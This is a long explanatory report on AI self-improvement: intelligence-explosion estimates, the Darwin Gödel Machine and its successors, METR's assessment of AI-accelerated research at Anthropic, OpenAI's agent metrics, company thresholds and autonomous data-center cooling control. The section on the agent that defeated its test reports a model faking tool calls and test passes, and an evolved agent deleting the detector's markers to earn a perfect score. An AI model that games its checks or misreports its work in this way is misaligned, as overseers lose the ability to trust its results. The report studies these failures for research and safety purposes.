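These counts do not represent the field. The interviewers invited 182 people and found some of those who accepted through searches for work on recursive self-improvement or through other participants' recommendations. People who find the subject pointless were less likely to take part. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as "exponential growth in AI capabilities", which the simple model produces at r = 1. A participant could accept that definition and still expect each doubling to take as long as the last.

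The paper by Chan and colleagues came a year after the interviews, in September 2026, and is the most prominent joint statement on the subject. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. They also say that productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

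They give Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This result also depends on a fast start. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes 12 months, a tenfold rise takes about three years at r = 1.9 and about eight years at r = 1.2.

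Agreement among companies, academics and policy researchers gives the paper weight as a warning, but it adds less as evidence because Davidson and Eth co-wrote the paper and it relies on the same estimates as earlier work. The paper acknowledges that the evidence on compute is mixed, that the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is indirect, and that it has no direct evidence on slow steps such as training runs. It recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on the last of these.

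## The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code

Economic models of self-improvement treat research as a single quantity, so they can't show what happens within a single round of improvement. Researchers can observe those steps in a program that edits its own code. Such a program needs grounds for accepting a change, and computer scientists have proposed two: a proof that the change is an improvement, or a good result on a test.

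### Proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, divides the Gödel machine into a part that works on the machine's task and a part that searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and a utility function, which is a formula for its expected future success. The proof searcher tries candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. When it finds a valid proof that making a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite. The new code can even replace the proof searcher.

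To meet this condition, a proof must show that switching now is better than waiting, because a machine that keeps its current code continues searching and may find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent and a formula can express the goal. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

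The guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never be able to adopt some good rewrites. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, add that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can judge every possible modification correctly. Neither result rules out proofs in particular cases. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher, where it may be easy to prove that the change is worth the brief time it takes without calculating the exact benefit.

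For practical software, the bigger obstacle is the lack of axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider a coding agent that runs on a language model and gains a new tool for testing its work. The tool could confuse the agent if it suits a different setup, even though it seems an obvious improvement. The outcome depends on the model's training and on the task. Nobody has axioms that predict how a large language model will respond to a new tool, so nobody can prove beforehand that the tool will help. But anyone can add the tool and count how many problems the agent solves.

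### How the loop works

The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes on that kind of evidence. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views a file or overwrites all of it. The agent's job is to fix and write software. Its own code is also software, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at its job also gets better at editing itself.

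The program then runs for 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, a store of all earlier agents that still work. The odds favour agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the proposed change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
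4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the best agents on the harder benchmark attempt 200 in total.
5. The program adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In the first step, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working offspring)

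An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20 percent gets about 0.05, so the program is about a tenth as likely to choose it. Once the stronger agent has nine working offspring, its weight also falls to 0.05. The program therefore uses its best agents heavily at first and then returns to those it has used less.

Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a program that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. Another ancestor, agent 24, replaced the crude editing tool with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another, and many later agents built on that change. Other useful edits made agents attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt.

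Much of the system stayed fixed. The researchers froze the language models, so no edit changed their parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the self-edits throughout. The agents also could not change the rule for choosing parents, the rule for entering the archive, the step in which o1 diagnoses failures, or the scoring. The edits improved only the harness around the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits how far this improvement can go.

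### What self-modification added

The researchers tested agents on resolving reported problems in open-source Python projects (SWE-bench) and on programming exercises in several languages (Polyglot). The best agent raised the score on a subset of SWE-bench from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the tasks used during the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

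These results are from 2025 and used models that are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The comparisons between versions of the program are more useful because they show which parts of the loop produced the gains.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
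| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version, the starting agent makes every edit, so the editor never improves and there is no recursion. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench. The full system gained 11 points more than that, which is evidence that better agents were also better editors. They also broke their own code less often, with 51 percent of new agents in the full system still able to edit code, compared with 33 percent when the editor stayed the same.

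But self-modification did better than the unchanging editor only when the program also explored many lines of descent. When the program always edited its highest-scoring agent, the agents still modified themselves but did only about as well as those the unchanging editor produced. Without an archive, the program made almost no progress.

The 11 points may overstate that gain. The full run cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed editor, and the better agents used more compute per task. The o1 model's prompts for diagnosing failures also included the benchmark's private tests, which could have let answers leak into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of leaked answers. They also ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar scores.

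The researchers tested whether the new harnesses worked with other language models and got mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot run gained little more than one point when they moved it to either of two Claude models. Some edits therefore helped models in general, while others mostly compensated for one model's weaknesses.

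### Successors in 2026

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot change the procedure that decides what to improve next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made that procedure editable in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that another system, Gödel Agent, also allows this.

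An editable procedure matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at judging research papers does not become a better programmer, so it gets no better at editing itself. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the original Darwin Gödel Machine made little progress on paper review. Hyperagents learned to predict, with a median accuracy of 71 percent, whether conferences had accepted papers. They started at zero only because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59 percent after the researchers rewrote its fixed procedure by hand for this task, and the difference from 71 percent was not statistically significant.

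A more informative experiment tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general about making improvements. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and had them improve an agent that graded solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 iterations, they raised the median score from zero to 62 percent, while the original meta agent left it at zero. The evolved meta agents had added a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track scores, both useful for almost any task. Part of the gain may again come from fixing the answer format.

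This is good evidence that a program can improve its ability to improve, but not that the process accelerates. When hyperagents with this earlier experience ran for 200 iterations on mathematics grading, they reached 64 percent, while those that started from scratch reached 61 percent. That difference was not statistically significant either, so the earlier experience, which clearly saved time, may not have raised the final score. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. It too used frozen language models and a fixed method of evaluation.

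In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) addressed a different limit by having agents change a language model's learned parameters. The agents ran post-training, which refines a model after its initial general training, on a model with 30 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different training recipes without human help. The final model scored 0.86 in a public reasoning competition and ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

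That result is closer to real AI development than a better editing tool is, but the loop is less recursive than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The agents doing the research did not improve from round to round. Each round restarted from the same human-checked base, and only a written search policy carried over. An earlier design, in which agents built on one another's unfinished work, had failed because unnoticed changes piled up. The result also comes from a single campaign on one benchmark, and nobody has replicated it.

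### The agent that defeated its test

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to evolve agents that faked tool use less often. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result. For example, it would report that its code had passed tests it had not run.

To detect faked tool calls, the researchers had each agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. The maximum score was 2, for an agent that never faked a call and used tools in every response. The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

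One agent scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing fake tool calls from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits in its ancestry, by deleting the code that added the markers. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could not detect them without the markers.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and they saw more of it when agents could read the scoring code. Hiding that code was not enough to prevent it, because the score depended on a log that the agent's own code produced. An outside test therefore needs both evidence and scoring rules that the system cannot alter.

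Selection makes such flaws worse, because the more variants a program tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a weakness in the test, and the selection rule then favours that variant as a parent. High scores can also come from luck. If 80 agents each attempt 60 tasks, with a 40 percent chance of solving any one of them, the best agent will typically score about 55 percent. Testing that agent on new tasks will expose the luck, which is one reason to give promising agents longer tests. But longer tests won't expose an agent that has disabled the detector, because it will get a perfect score every time.

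A test can also mislead without tampering. In the third round of A-Evolve-Training, the agents raised their internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly by improving on equation puzzles, but the competition score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The system then changed its policy, accepted a lower internal score of 0.89 in the next round, and reached 0.86 in the competition.

Shi and colleagues present this as the system discovering that its own measure had stopped being useful. That is fair, but people had already told it, in its fixed instructions, to treat the competition score as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. Without an outside score, 0.93 would have looked like a breakthrough. The system also used the competition score to plan its later rounds, so the final 0.86 does not come from a completely independent test.

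### Learning without new outside information

If a system has no outside test at all and learns only from its own output, information theory limits what it can gain. Suppose one model learns something about a fact W from its original training data, and a second model trains only on the first model's output. Then

information about W in the second model ≤ information about W in the first

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which assumes that no other information about W enters, whether from new data, human corrections or a filter that selects outputs. Under that assumption, writing about two untested drugs cannot teach a model which one works better.

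The limit applies to information about the world, not to skill. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, but a program that knows the rules can still improve for a long time by working out their consequences. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go this way, using the rules to determine who had won each game.

Training on unfiltered output can also lose information. A simple example is a bell curve fitted to 100 numbers, then refitted repeatedly, each time to 100 new numbers drawn from the previous curve. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the expected variance, a measure of spread, falls by 1 percent per generation. After 100 generations it is about 37 percent of the original. This calculation assumes that each curve is fitted only to the previous one's output, that samples stay the same size, and that nothing filters them.

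Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Shumailov and colleagues, who studied it over successive generations of models. They also cite Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny share of AI-generated data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. In these cases, AI output contaminates the training data by accident, so the results do not carry over directly to a system that tests its output and keeps only what passes.

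A reliable filter violates the assumption behind the limit because each verdict adds outside information. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes systems that train on their own solutions after a verifier has filtered or scored them. But a single pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only about what the test measures. When only the model evaluates its own work, revision often improves the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues describe a study of nine language models in which revising literary translations mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and less consistently improved how well they conveyed the original meaning.

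The Darwin Gödel Machine gets its outside information from tests that people wrote for each programming task. These tests provide less information as scores approach 100 percent, and an agent with a perfect score cannot become a parent, so the system needs harder tests to continue. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe one attempt at this, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This keeps the tests from becoming too easy, but it also means that something has to check the evaluators.

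Good tests are also expensive. Evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers about $350. To test one change to how a language model learns, a laboratory needs a full training run, and it needs another to check that the result wasn't luck. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* proposes a cheaper method, in which one model predicts how much a change will help and a small number of real runs correct its predictions. This would speed up the self-improvement loop, but it would also give the system a new score to exploit, since a change can get a high predicted score without improving the trained model.

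## How much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

In an AI company's self-improvement loop, researchers decide what to try, agents write and run much of the code, and the resulting models become the next agents. Zhang and colleagues measured how much self-modification added to the Darwin Gödel Machine by running it again with an editor that never improved. Nobody can rerun Anthropic or OpenAI without AI, so estimates of AI's contribution have to rely on how fast the models improve, what staff report and what agents can do alone.

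The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

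### What METR could see

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and the test scores of unreleased models. They also saw staff surveys and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

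METR saw far more than outsiders usually do, but its access had limits. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

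Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version lacks key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

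Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone worried about the pace of AI, but the redactions still prevent anyone outside the two organisations from checking the main conclusion.

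METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### How much faster the models are improving

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

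| Analysis of test scores | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure, from its Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the chance that the main analysis is wrong. If the true value were 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

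METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to popular tests less than its competitors do, so comparing it with them would understate its progress. The choice between these explanations matters because 1.4 is a 40 percent increase and 1.9 is a 90 percent increase.

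Anthropic's own figure is lower mainly because it leaves out the newest unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three internal models, which finished training between July and October and which outsiders can't test.

The public record is less clear about whether progress has sped up. Anthropic calculated that its leading models had gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above the trend, which is within the margin of error. The released models alone could therefore reflect one unusually good model and no lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes this but argues that the internal models rule it out.

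The index also has weaknesses that more data of the same kind would not fix. It measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on a growing number of the tests. METR does not know how far the acceleration extends to work with less clearly defined goals. METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the index could err in either direction.

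### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A company that trains on more compute each year can expect steady progress, so training compute could explain faster progress only if its growth had also sped up. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on that growth. The finding covers only training compute, so more compute for experiments, more staff or better ideas could still have contributed.

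METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes how uncertain METR considers this number. The estimate is a judgment based on many kinds of evidence, much of it redacted. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

One possible cause of faster AI progress is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures of capability. The best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

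Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so much of the earlier period in METR's comparison covers non-reasoning models, which improved more slowly. If reasoning models simply improve faster, the rate after October 2025 would be higher than the earlier average even if AI had done no research. METR lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons its estimate may be too high, but the public can't tell how large the correction should be.

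AI may have contributed more than the raw figures indicate. Before the assessment, METR had reason to expect no marked acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Doubling the pace would therefore probably take a large increase in something other than compute, and AI labour is the obvious candidate. If Anthropic would have slowed down without it, AI's contribution should be measured from that slower pace, which nobody observed.

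METR found no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It also sees a significant risk that more capable models will speed up progress further. The 1.9-fold increase alone does not establish that progress will speed up further, because it compares two average rates and Anthropic could stay at the higher one.

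### Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled its pace

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling due to AI. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

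These statements can be consistent with METR, because the pace of progress can double without AI alone having doubled it. Suppose the pace rises from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is consistent with what Anthropic reported. If the pace had instead tripled, with the same share of the increase due to AI, AI would have multiplied it by 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1, and Anthropic's statement would be wrong.

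The two accounts also cover different dates. METR's conclusion is about October and draws on models that Anthropic had not finished training in August. Both accounts can be right, but each is so uncertain that their agreement proves little.

### Why a worker's speed-up is not the company's

Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

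One reason is that people tend to think of the tasks where AI helps most. If a researcher spends half her week writing code and AI makes that part 12 times faster, she does her whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. She may also spend the saved time on work that was not worth doing before, such as making twelve charts where one would have been enough, which increases her output but adds little to anyone's understanding.

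Other losses appear only at the company level. Researchers share a limited supply of chips, so a team with twelve times as many ideas can't run twelve times as many large experiments. Someone also has to review the extra code and decide which results to trust. Two people whose agents do the same analysis may each report a large gain, even though the company needed the analysis only once.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer when they used AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). They believed the tools had made them faster. Today's tools are much better, so the trial is weak evidence of their effect, but it is a good reason to distrust polls that ask people to estimate their own speed.

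Repeating the trial would be the best way to settle the matter, and METR began a repeat in August 2025. But AI tools had become so popular that many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without them. Those who expected to lose most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who had several agents working at once. Becker and colleagues consider the new data an unreliable guide to the tools' current effect.

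Code counts don't rely on self-assessment, but they have other problems. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models to estimate what this implies for research, and all of them suggested that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

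If code has a one-third weight in a simple formula for research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. The result depends on that weight and on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa also has to assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is a weak point because agents can easily write long-winded code. His conclusion concerns individual researchers, and others at METR disagree with it.

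### OpenAI's figures on its own agents

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. A count of interventions does not distinguish a small correction from an idea that rescued the project.

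The Rundown AI points out that the success rates also leave out attempts whose outcome was uncertain. If agents attempted 100 tasks, succeeded at 40, failed at 20 and left 40 unclear, the reported success rate would be 67 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. Difficult research probably produces more unclear outcomes than routine programming, so the reported rates are likely to be least reliable for the tasks that matter most.

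OpenAI also counts 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday. This ratio measures how much work people hand over to agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading it as the number of researchers that agents could replace. An agent may spend a day on an experiment that nobody would have paid a person to run.

In mid-August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began keeping track in January 2025. Some teams stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now solve most of them. These changes suggest that AI helps researchers run experiments, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew over the same period, which would have led to more experiments anyway. OpenAI had no comparison group that could separate the two effects.

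According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Only a few staff seemed comfortable directing many agents at once, and most used them sparingly. Part of the possible speed-up may therefore depend on people learning to manage agents, which could happen even if the models don't improve.

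Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, from September 2026, he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Success rates in daily use can still rise even if the agents stay the same, because staff give them more suitable tasks as they learn what agents do well. Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, though it may miss improvements that come from people and agents working together.

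### What agents can do without people

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without that human help in two "shadow evaluations", in which the agents tackled the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did the engineering, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

The authors knew the questions better than almost any other reviewer would, which makes their verdict informative. But they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been hard to please. The companies have since built stronger models.

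The rejections are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's research pace. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". An assistant that takes over the engineering can save a research team a lot of time even if the papers it writes by itself are bad.

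Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervise this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation rests on a short record and assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was, which the shadow evaluations suggest may not be true.

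### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the biggest offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Investors may well pay more for a company whose models improve twice as fast as before. But evidence of rapid self-improvement could also bring regulation or trigger the company's own safety commitments, so Anthropic also has reasons not to report a high number. METR was not paid, which removes one source of bias, but Anthropic still chose what the public could read.

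OpenAI was reporting on the usefulness of the kind of agents it sells. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and that month the company announced that it had met the target by its own definition. Its admissions about human intervention are more credible than the announcement because they make the product look less impressive.

### The companies' thresholds for self-improvement

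Both companies have committed in advance to watch for certain levels of self-improvement. OpenAI sets its levels in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI must then meet its High standard for security controls, which are meant to prevent theft of the model.

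A model reaches the Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research. The sign would be either an agent that does research better than human scientists, or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasting several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for this level.

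OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High. This rating describes how much the model helps individual researchers, so it does not imply any particular speed-up for the company. The Critical threshold does concern the company's overall pace, but it requires a fivefold increase. METR thinks Anthropic has doubled its rate of progress, which would still be far short of that threshold.

Anthropic has compared itself with a much lower threshold, a twofold speedup, and has had trouble showing whether it is above or below it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of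 it.

In its August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes this to Anthropic's models now scoring too well on the company's best tests for the results to be informative. Anthropic was also less certain in the private version of the report than in the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

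A central estimate so close to the threshold is poor support for a firm "not yet". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to precede the danger.

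Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. That was her own reading, and some of her colleagues who did the assessment disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the evidence. McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

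## AI that runs and redesigns data centers

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are also critical infrastructure because banks, hospitals and governments depend on them. An AI system that improves a data center can therefore both control infrastructure and contribute to the next generation of AI. Google has used such systems since 2016, starting with its server cooling equipment.

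### Cooling control at Google

A data center's pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect one another, and the best settings change with the weather and the load, so fixed rules can't cover every situation. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that learned from past readings from thousands of sensors. Some of its neural networks predicted energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid settings that would break operating limits. The system recommended settings to the operators, who decided whether to use them.

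The recommendations reduced cooling energy by up to 40 percent, but the saving for the whole data center was much smaller. Evans and Gao report a 15 percent reduction in overhead, all the energy that does not go to the computing equipment. If a data center used 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 on computing, cutting overhead by 15 percent would save 1.8 of the 112 units, or 1.6 percent of its total energy.

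Operators told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 Google therefore let the system control the equipment directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. One cycle works like this:

1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
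3. The system discards actions if it has low confidence in them or if they would break safety limits that the operators have set.
4. It chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it from the cloud to the data center.
5. A local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.
6. If monitoring shows that the AI has broken a safety limit, the equipment automatically returns to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the conventional on-site rules then take over.

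The local check in step 5 is a safety envelope, because it can block a bad instruction even if the AI's own checks have failed. Step 6 works because the old rules can still run the plant, though less efficiently. Gamble and Gao also mention a smooth transfer between the AI and the old rules, so the switch does not jolt the equipment.

This change moved people from in the loop to on the loop. In MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind said that, as far as he knew, nobody had used an autonomous industrial control system on this scale before. An operator could review one action in five minutes, so speed did not force the change. But reviewing every action would mean 288 decisions a day at each site, and the operators had already found the recommendations too much work. The number of decisions can therefore take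 people out of a control loop even when they have time to review each one.

Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30 percent better nine months later. They attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Because the baseline is historical, other changes at the sites could also have contributed.

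The 30 percent saving is also lower than the earlier 40 percent, but the two were measured differently, so they can't be used to judge which system was better. Google had restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which would save more energy but leave less room for error.

### A stronger test in two commercial buildings

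In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a similar system at a university and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The AI and the conventional controller from Trane, a building-management company, ran the cooling on alternate days, so both faced similar weather. The AI used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI kept within the comfort limits about as often as Trane's controller did.

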